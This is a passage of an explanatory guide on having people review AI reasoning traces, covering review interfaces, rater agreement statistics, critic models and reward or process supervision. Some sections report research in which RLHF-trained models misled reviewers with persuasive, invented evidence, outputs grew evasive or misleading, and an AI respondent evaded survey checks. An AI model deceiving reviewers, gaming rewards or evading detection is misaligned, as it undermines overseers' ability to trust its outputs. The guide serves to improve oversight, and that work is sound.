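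Comparing two outputs avoids the need for an absolute standard. LangChain's *Pairwise annotation queues for comparing agent outputs* recommends it for qualities that are hard to score on a rubric, such as tone or style. The reviewer sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one, or calls them equal. However, the better output can still be wrong. If the correct refund for the headphones is $80, and the old prompt gives $70 and the new one $72, the new prompt wins even though the customer is still $8 short. The shop could use pass or fail for the refund amount and comparisons for the wording of the reply. It should also shuffle which version appears on the left, because a reviewer who knows which one is new may want it to win.

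#### Label or written correction

A correction takes more time but produces something the team can reuse. Typing "$80" takes a second and gives the shop an entry for its answer key. Rewriting the whole reply may take five minutes and is worth it mainly if the team plans to train on the result. LangSmith and Langfuse both store corrected outputs, and in LangSmith the reviewer can edit an output and send it straight to a test set.

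LangSmith also offers an option in between, called an assertion, in which the reviewer writes down what an acceptable output must do. For the headphones, this might be "refunds $80 and acknowledges the crackle". Many different replies can satisfy an assertion, whereas a test that compares outputs with one rewritten reply may penalise a good answer for its phrasing.

#### Suggestions before or after

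A model can propose a label for each trace, and the tool can show the proposal before or after the reviewer decides. Showing it first saves time. HumanSignal recommends using a model's labels to find the turns most likely to be problematic, so that experts can focus on those. But a reviewer who first reads "pass, fee correctly applied" may check only the fee and miss the crackle.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when the interface made them stop and think when making a decision. That is a reason to show the model's suggested verdict only after the reviewer has recorded their own. The reviewer may then change their mind, and the tool keeps both their original and final verdicts. The agreement rate would mean very little if the reviewer saw the suggestion first, but this way the shop learns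 how often the model agrees with a person who hasn't seen its answer. It also catches some of the owner's slips.

For routine items, showing the model's suggestions first can be worthwhile. When a model only has to flag the language of a message, a wrong suggestion is obvious and does little harm. The shop could show suggestions first for such fields and hide them for the verdict.

### Interfaces for editing the reasoning

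In the tools above, a reviewer judges reasoning that the model has already finished. Some researchers have built interfaces where a person edits the reasoning and the model continues from the edited version.

Pang and colleagues built a tool called Hippo. It uses a second model to split DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into topics, which it displays as a tree. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part before the model writes its answer. Hippo also pauses to request details where the second model flags the user's circumstances as relevant. An early prototype paused at every step, which took too much of the user's attention.

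Sixteen regular chatbot users tried both Hippo and a plain text box in which they could edit the same kind of reasoning. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money, and then rated nine statements from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were higher with Hippo than with the text box for control (5.75 versus 4.19), making sense of the reasoning (6.44 versus 5.19) and awareness of the model's assumptions (6.25 versus 4.69).

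Satisfaction with the answer rose from 5.50 to 6.06, but with 16 people a difference that small could easily be chance. The same is true of participants' ratings of whether they had gained useful insights. Their confidence in their own decision rose from 5.06 to 6.06, but this is weak evidence because the result barely passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.049) and was one of nine tested. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anyone decided better, and Pang and colleagues don't claim that the edits made the reasoning more accurate.

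How people used the tree is at least as informative as the ratings. Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but they rarely edited anything otherwise. With the text box, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit but not where to start. Reviewers given a blank correction field may well do the same, and a specific question such as "Did the customer report a fault?" will probably prompt more input.

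*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) reports better answers with an interface that draws the model's steps as a graph. The user can flag a step, remove it along with everything that depends on it, or type in a new step for the model to continue from. The 24 participants were recruited from a university and had backgrounds in computing. The model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which was already two years old at the time. One group used the interface, while the comparison group could read the reasoning but could only accept the answer or have the model start again.

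| Share of answers correct | Read only | Edit the steps |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning tasks, such as scheduling a conference | 68.0% | 92.0% |

People using the graph also finished faster, averaging 285 seconds compared with 411, although they took longer on problems the model had solved correctly on its first try. They made about two changes per task. Trust rose from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

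Much of the gain in accuracy may come from the users' own work. In one problem, a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the model had to count the legs on the farm. It correctly reached 98, then added 2 for the farmer. A user deleted that last step, which corrected the answer without any further reasoning by the model. The user clearly knew what answer to expect. Users who typed in a missing fact or redid a sum also solved part of the problem themselves. To measure what the interface adds, the study would have needed a group of people solving the same problems without the model.

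The study by Pather and colleagues can't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of editing, because the comparison group had neither. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people edit in both conditions. Pather and colleagues also give no margins of error and don't report how many problems each person worked on. Their paper is careless in places. For example, its citation for a known weakness of language models is to a paper on audio and video. The figures are reasonable evidence that people who can spot a simple error can also fix it. They don't show that the same would happen with a current model, whose remaining errors are harder to spot. Pather and colleagues warn that users may miss subtle errors or steer the model towards a wrong answer they already believe.

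The rise in trust is a mixed result. In Pang's study, seven people read the final answer more cautiously after working with the tree, and seven less cautiously. People who edit the reasoning may feel that the conclusion is theirs and check it less.

For the shop, such an interface is more useful for diagnosis. The owner can replace step 3 with "the customer reports a fault" and have the assistant continue from there ten times. If it refunds $80 every time, the assistant's mistake was in reading the message. If it still deducts the fee, it is also applying the policy incorrectly. This requires a model that shows its full reasoning and will continue from an altered version, and a tool that saves the original step, the replacement and the new result.

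Redrawing a trace can also hide mistakes. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) uses a second model to label and summarise the reasoning before the software draws it as a diagram or a timeline. This makes a long trace much easier to follow, but the summary can remove the mistake the reviewer is looking for. Reviewers should be able to open the original text with one click, and their labels should attach to that text.

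### How a poor setup shows

The easiest fault to test for is untraceable labels. The team picks ten old labels and tries to find the exact version of the prompt, policy and rubric behind each. If it fails on three of them, it can't safely use the collection to compare prompts, however careful the reviewers were.

Skipped items are harder to notice because the totals look normal. Suppose the tool queues 100 random refunds, the owner judges 80 and skips 20, and 24 of the 80 are wrong. The dashboard shows a failure rate of 30%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 24%, if every skipped refund was fine, to 44%, if every one was wrong. The higher figure is more likely than it looks, because people tend to skip long or confusing cases, and models tend to fail on those too. A "can't decide" button with a box for the reason keeps these items in the count.

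In LangSmith, the "Requeue" button moves an item to the end of the reviewer's own queue, while "Delete" removes it for everybody. If the team assigns another reviewer later, completed items stay complete, so the new reviewer never has to look at them.

Near-perfect agreement can mean that the model is very good or that reviewers are accepting every suggestion. To find out which, the team can plant some suggestions it knows to be wrong. If a reviewer who normally accepts 98% of suggestions also accepts 15 of 20 planted errors, the 98% is worthless as evidence about the model. Time per item also helps, since nobody can read a five-step refund trace and the policy clause in four seconds. If reviewers are accepting suggestions without checking them, the usual remedy is to hide each suggestion until the reviewer has decided, or to assign fewer traces.

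## Getting labels that can be trusted

So far the shop's labels have all come from its owner. Once the owner hires two people to share the reading, the same refund might pass or fail depending on who picks it up, and the failure rate becomes partly a measure of the reviewers. For a batch of 1,000 refunds, a sound procedure would look like this (the quantities are invented):

1. Choose the reviewers by having each candidate judge 30 refunds that the owner has already settled.
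2. Write guidelines, including the borderline cases that turned up in the first hundred traces.
3. Run a pilot. Both reviewers label the same 40 refunds separately, then go through their differences with the owner, who rewrites whatever confused them.
4. Label the batch, sending a random 200 of the refunds to both reviewers.
5. Settle the disagreements, and keep both original labels on file.
6. Throughout, mix in refunds with known answers, perhaps one in twenty.

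### Reviewers who can do the task

A trial on real cases is better evidence of a reviewer's ability than a CV. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had contractors review code written by a model. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, but some lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular library behaves. Similarly, a careful reader who has never owned wireless earbuds might not know enough to judge a refund request for them.

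Online platforms can supply reviewers within hours, but a team may have to reject many of them. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several, excluded 23 of its 41 crowd workers for inattention and poor annotations. Some workers also lie about who they are. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the survey fee.

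Reviewers seem to become more accurate with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked workers from the platform Prolific to research whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave drawn from the same pool. Some of that gain could have come from less accurate workers dropping out. Even so, a team should expect its earliest labels to be its worst and recheck some of them at the end.

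### Guidelines and the pilot

The borderline cases are the most useful part of the guidelines. A rule such as "Fail any refund that breaks the policy" doesn't help reviewers judge a refund given for a crackle. Each borderline case needs a ruling and a reason, so that reviewers can apply the same reasoning to cases the guidelines don't list.

| What the customer reports | Fault? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
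| Left side crackles now and then | Yes | An occasional fault is still a fault |
| Battery lasts two hours, listing promised six | Yes | The item doesn't do what the shop advertised |
| Stopped working after falling in the bath | No | The customer caused the damage |
| Sounds "a bit thin" | Ask the owner | Could be taste or a failing speaker |

Splitting a verdict into several questions makes it more informative, but the answers can still influence one another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to check outputs for ten types of error. Some outputs answered a different prompt from the one shown. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the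 other answers. To limit this, the shop can require reviewers to cite the evidence for each error, such as the policy clause or the line in the order record.

Reviewers can also miss errors when a text makes a good overall impression. *Averaging Bias* (2026) looks at summaries that human annotators had passed as faithful to the source, but in which five model judges all flagged at least one sentence. A manual check confirmed errors among them, including invented content and overstatement. People had also passed some individual sentences that contained unsupported claims. A reviewer who checks each factual statement before giving an overall verdict should miss fewer errors, but will work more slowly.

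The pilot tests the guidelines and shows how reviewers work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot with programmers for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that people judged a program mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs. A team that learns this in the pilot can supply harder tests. If the shop finds that its reviewers never open the order record, it can move the record to the top of the page.

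### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two reviewers' verdicts on the 200 shared refunds come out like this:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| First reviewer fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. But two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

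κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first reviewer passes 85% of refunds and the second passes 80%. If they gave out verdicts at random at those rates, both would pass a refund 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80) and both would fail it 3% of the time (0.15 × 0.20). Chance agreement is therefore 71%, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is much less reassuring than 85%. Kappa is lower because they often disagree about failures. The second reviewer disputes a third of the refunds that the first one failed, and the first disputes half of those that the second failed, so their lists of the assistant's errors would be quite different.

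Kappa is also an estimate. With 200 shared refunds, its 95% range is roughly 0.31 to 0.65, so a rise to 0.55 next month wouldn't show that the new guidelines had worked.

Kappa can be unstable when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant improves, and on the next 200 refunds each reviewer fails 10, but never the same ones. Agreement rises to 90% while kappa falls to about −0.05. The low kappa is fair here, because the reviewers don't agree on a single failure, but with so few failures, a handful of different verdicts could change it a lot. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. For the first table, AC1 is about 0.79, while kappa is 0.48. Hosking and colleagues report AC1 values from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer, which shouldn't be read as kappas. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026),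 a study of the persuasive tactics of undisclosed AI agents, reports a kappa of 0.835 between two people checking a model's annotations of cognitive biases.

All of these statistics measure only how much reviewers agree. If both reviewers mistakenly believe that the fee applies to phone cases, they will agree perfectly on the wrong label.

### Why reviewers disagree

The owner now goes through the 30 disputed refunds with both reviewers. In 8 of them (also an invented number), one reviewer looks again and immediately withdraws the verdict, having misread a date or missed a line. Careless mistakes like these tend to be scattered across all kinds of refund. Smaller batches may prevent them, and so may better working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training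 among the problems US data workers face.

In another 15 refunds, both reviewers defend their verdicts by quoting the same guideline. Most of these concern missing accessories, because the guidelines never settled whether headphones that arrive without their charging cable are faulty. Replacing a reviewer wouldn't fix this. The owner has to decide the case, add it to the guidelines, and have someone re-mark the earlier refunds it affects. Written reasons make such disagreements much easier to spot. The annotators in *How Far Did They Go?* recorded theirs, and the low agreement in one category turned out to involve a difference in definition. The people tended to count a comment as biased merely because it was emotional, which the model had a strict rule against.

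That leaves 7 refunds where the reviewers know the facts, accept the rule and still disagree, for instance about whether a correct but curt reply is good enough. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two raters scored the trustworthiness of claims and averaged 3.53 and 2.75. They disagreed mostly in the middle and upper part of the scale, so subtracting a constant from the more generous rater's scores wouldn't have reconciled them. The raters seem more likely to have applied different standards than to have been careless. If the reviewers' disagreement is about shop policy, the owner can settle it. Otherwise, keeping both labels and reporting the split is more honest than recording a verdict that a different pair of reviewers might have reversed.

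When it's hard to tell a mistake from a difference of judgment, the owner can show each reviewer some of their own earlier refunds again without telling them. A reviewer who contradicts their earlier verdict a week later isn't consistently applying a different standard.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote removes many slips but does little about mistakes that most reviewers share. In the first wave of Jain and colleagues' study, the majority of five or six workers was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals. If five workers were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the workers tended to get the same sentences wrong.

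### Items with known answers

Refund cases with known answers can expose errors that the reviewers share. These cases have to look like all the others and include some hard ones, because an easy case tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention. The mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study were an easy check of this kind. Workers correctly rated the mismatched answer below its partner more than 97% of the time, yet crowd workers in a later experiment in the study missed many factual errors.

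A small number of planted items is enough to catch a reviewer who is guessing, but not to separate good reviewers from very good ones. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Quality checks may not catch a reviewer who pastes every reasoning trace into a chatbot. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks across 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and questions designed to detect AI.

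### Reviewers who use a language model

This matters most when a team collects human labels to check a model judge. If the labels secretly come from a similar model, their agreement with the judge is very weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

The best-known early evidence that paid workers use language models comes from a writing task, where the temptation to do so is greater than with pass-or-fail labels. In June 2023, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, checked its results against keystroke records, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries. The study covered only 46 summaries, and the researchers had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

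*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing them the text as an image they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, workers who received the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the essential terms, and blocking copy-and-paste removes one of the better clues that someone has used a model. Asking workers afterwards is also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 identified as model users by the strictest signs admitted it.

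Both studies date from the first year of ChatGPT, and the later evidence conflicts. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed language-model use, most often from the style of the writing or from suspiciously fast work. These are impressions, and a worker with a polished style could lose pay because of them. (Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

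Other results are more reassuring. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's own checker identified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. However, the study's lead author works for Prolific, and the checker may perform differently when a person consults a chatbot only on the difficult items. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) also finds that AI-assisted submissions are uncommon, but that they are routinely approved.

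Professional labelling has the problem too. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. How often labellers use AI probably varies by platform and task. A shop with two reviewers can talk to them about it, allow AI for chores such as translating a customer's message, and ask them to note when they used it.

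### How outputs mislead honest reviewers

Even competent, attentive reviewers working unaided can be influenced by how an answer sounds. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers who didn't know about these instructions then checked the answers for errors. The researchers annotated 300 examples themselves to get a better estimate of the truth. Compared with these annotations, the crowd workers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Their ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also positively correlated (0.68).

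The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so independent experts would have been better judges, and the models are now old. But there's no obvious reason why people would have stopped trusting a confident tone, as in "I've checked your order, and the restocking fee applies", which sounds as if somebody has looked into it.

If reviewers reward a confident tone, training on their verdicts could teach a model to produce it. Wen and colleagues tested for such an effect with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's judgments. The model either answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, or wrote a program. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question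 and could consult the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

Training made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. People's approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while their own accuracy fell:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
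|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The right-hand column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times. Reviewers tried just as hard with the trained model, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. On the questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer wrote.

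The study became a standard warning about human feedback, but a later check of its code undermines part of it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model's input never included the passage. The model being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on the passage, so it could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

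Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not rerun the human study or the other two setups, though they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team had told them the limited information was part of the design, but Chandna and colleagues reply that a company training a real product would consider it a serious bug.

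The dispute is about why the model became misleading. The human verdicts still stand, and they show that people short of time approve wrong answers more often when those answers are made persuasive. Even before RLHF, the readers were wrong about 42% of the time on a two-way choice, where guessing would be wrong half the time. They had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, which takes most people about 15 minutes. The study no longer supports the stronger claim that ordinary RLHF produces a misleading model by default.

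*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect but did not measure reviewers' mistakes. In its experiment, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, and on a test called Marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements.

The shop's best protection is to let reviewers form a view before the assistant can influence it. The review page can first show the order, the policy and the customer's message, and ask what the refund should be. It can reveal the assistant's reasoning and reply after the reviewer answers. A reviewer who has already entered $80 will then question a reply that offers $72.

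### Help from model-written critiques

Reviewers can also get help from a second model that points out possible errors in the output. McAleese and colleagues trained such a critic, CriticGPT, to comment on code. To know which comments were right, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

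CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. People working alone made fewer comments, which McAleese and colleagues consider the main reason for the gap. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. In a further test, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The resulting critiques were much more thorough than those written by people alone, and about as thorough as the critic's own. They contained fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than the critic's, but more than people's unaided critiques. The contractors therefore helped mostly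 by removing bad comments, though they missed some.

A critic that makes more comments catches more real bugs but also invents more false ones, and no setting removes this trade-off. McAleese and colleagues let the user adjust the balance. They generate 28 critiques per answer and pick one based on its predicted quality plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it comments on. They don't know which setting produces the best labels.

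They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers found a problem that serious in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and someone who has just read a criticism may be inclined to accept it. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that the first reviewer had missed.

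False alarms become a bigger burden as the assistant improves. Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 40 refunds in 100 are wrong, the critic raises 32 real alarms and 6 false ones. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, it raises 4 real alarms and 9 or 10 false ones. The reviewer then has to reject most of its alarms without getting into the habit of rejecting them all.

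The 2024 experiment used short pieces of code and artificial bugs, and it didn't test which part of the help was useful. Jain and colleagues tested this with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different parts of its output to separate groups of people and compared accuracy on 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and did worse than people.

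Without help, people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help improved accuracy significantly. On sentences the AI judged correctly, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and on those it misjudged, they did no worse than without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

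The benefit disappeared in the next main wave of experiments, when the same pool of workers had more practice. The evidence made no measurable difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. Such help may also steer reviewers in ways that accuracy on single sentences doesn't measure. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a feasibility study on scientific reviewing that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues the human supervisors notice.

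For refunds, then, the helper should show only the policy clause, the delivery date and the customer's exact words before the reviewer decides. The shop can also switch the help off for a random tenth of the refunds with known answers. If reviewers do just as well without it, the shop can switch it off altogether.

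## Using reviews to improve the model's reasoning

Once the shop has labels it can trust, it can start changing the assistant. The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt, which takes an afternoon and only a few review notes. The hardest is to train a second model to score the assistant, which takes thousands of labels and someone who knows how to train models. Either way, the shop needs to test whether the assistant has improved on refunds that nobody looked at while making the change.

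The shop has to hold back some labelled refunds to test whether a change helps. In the batch of 1,000, the 200 that both reviewers labelled are the obvious choice because their labels are the most reliable. Nobody should look through them for ideas, paste them into the prompt or train on them. Suppose the old assistant got 36 of the 200 wrong (the shop's figures are invented, as before). After a change, the assistant gets 20 of those right but gets 6 others wrong that it used to get right, which leaves 22 failures. If the change made no real difference, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 6 would turn up about once in a hundred tries, so the gain is probably real. A split at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 would turn up about one time in three.

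The 200 held-out refunds become a less reliable test the more the team uses them to choose between prompts. If the team tries thirty prompts and keeps the one that scores best, part of that prompt's lead is luck, and the team should confirm it on next week's refunds. Test data can also leak into training through near-copies, for instance when one customer's first complaint is in the training data and their second is in the test.

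Held-out refunds also test the assistant only on refunds. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. It got 17.8% of new GSM8K problems wrong, but 64.6% of the pre-algebra problems in another collection. The second set may be somewhat harder, but a team that had tested only on GSM8K would not have seen the higher error rate. If the shop wants the same assistant to handle exchanges, it needs some labelled exchanges.

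### From a prompt edit to a reward model

Of the ways to use reviews, editing the prompt needs the fewest labels. A dozen notes about the same mistake are enough to write a rule. The notes matter more than the verdicts, because the writer can't turn "fail" into an instruction. The team should test the rule on complaints its author never saw. For example, if every note was about crackling, the test should include a complaint that the sound cuts out on the bus.

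A regression test is a saved case, like the headphones refund, that the team reruns several times after every later change because outputs vary. It needs one trace and a settled correction, which is $80 in this example. Passing the test is no evidence that the model will handle new cases correctly, because the team will have edited the prompt until it passed.

The team can also paste a corrected case into the prompt, with the correct reasoning written out. The correction must cover the steps as well as the refund amount, because the model will imitate both. Examples are most useful where a rule is hard to state, as with borderline faults. But the model may pick up the wrong feature. If both examples of a fault involve headphones and end in a full refund, the assistant may become too willing to give full refunds for headphones, so the team should test it on other products, such as kettles.

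Fine-tuning on corrections needs hundreds or thousands of complete traces, but it can be worth the effort. Uesato and colleagues' model got 41.5% of the GSM8K problems wrong when it had five worked examples in the prompt and its answers were chosen by a vote among 96 attempts. After fine-tuning on about 7,100 solutions written by people, it got 22.3% wrong with the same kind of vote. They started with a 2022 model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so a current model would probably gain less. Fine-tuning also makes rules harder to change. If the restocking fee rises from 10% to 15%, a prompt needs one edit, while a fine-tuned model may have learned the old fee from two thousand examples. It seems safer to use fine-tuning to teach the model how to reason about faults and to leave the numbers in the prompt.

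If a team fine-tunes a model on all of its own traces that reached the right final answer, some of those traces will contain bad reasoning. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, estimated that about 7% of the solutions in one widely used training set had flawed reasoning, although every solution had passed a check of its final answer. A reviewer who reads the steps can remove such traces. After fine-tuning, the team should also test the model on tasks unrelated to the corrections, such as questions about delivery, because new weights can change its behaviour on any task.

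Training on preferences needs two outputs for the same refund and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, needs no reward model. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model so that training doesn't move too far from it. Reviewers can give a preference quickly, but it doesn't record their reason, so if the better replies also happen to be longer, the model may learn to write longer replies than necessary. A fair test uses new comparisons, by people who don't know which version wrote which reply, and a pass-or-fail check on the refund amount. It needs many comparisons, because if the new version wins 60 out of 100, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

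A reward model costs the most, because it has to learn from the labels how to judge outputs that nobody has read. The team can then use it to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, pick the best of several outputs, or flag doubtful ones for a person to review. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident, errors on the remaining problems fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A shop could have its staff handle the cases its system declines.

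The team should test a reward model by comparing its scores with people's labels on new outputs from the current assistant. A reward model learns to recognize the mistakes of the assistant that produced its training data. Once the assistant has improved, its remaining mistakes may be of a different kind, so the team has to label some of those too.

### Labels on the answer and labels on the steps

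Outcome supervision trains a model on judgments of its final answer, while process supervision trains it on judgments of each step leading to that answer. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, rewards for outcomes take little effort to produce wherever a checker exists. Rewards for steps give more detail, but they take more effort to collect and are easier to exploit if badly specified.

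A reward model trained on step labels, called a process reward model, scores every step. Suppose it scores the headphones refund like this:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Looks up the order: $80, delivered 24 days ago | 0.98 |
| Finds the fee clause | 0.95 |
| Concludes that the customer changed their mind | 0.60 |
| Deducts 10% and refunds $72 | 0.97 |

If each score is the probability that the step is right, given that the earlier ones were, then the probability that the whole chain is right is their product:

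0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 0.54

The refund's score of 0.54 is close to even odds, and the reviewer can use the 0.60 to see where to look. A model trained only on outcomes might give the same score, but the reviewer would then have to reread all four steps to find out why.

Multiplying the step scores together penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of about 0.54, although none of them looks weak. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but a solution with one doubtful step then gets the same score as one with five equally doubtful steps.

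### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, published the first full comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. For the step labels, annotators saw a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators disagreed too often with others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

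A model rewarded only for correct final answers and one fine-tuned on people's written solutions got similar shares of problems wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among the problems each answered correctly, the first model made at least one faulty step in 19.8% of cases and the second in 11.4%. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, the first model reached the correct answer, 12, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

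The figures for faulty reasoning are rough. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if two raters must both find an error, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

Using a reward model to choose among 96 solutions removed most of the faulty reasoning, and how the reward model was trained made little difference. With the fine-tuned model, a reward model trained on final answers cut faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4%, and one trained on step labels cut it to 3.5%. Although the first was trained without step labels, its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, compared with only 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They add that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other work, such as keeping customers satisfied, a bad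 step like flattery can improve the outcome.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reached a different conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used GPT-4 and the MATH dataset, which is much harder than GSM8K. Labellers marked a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and positive if it was correct and moved towards the solution. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method, and in nearly all of the work they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

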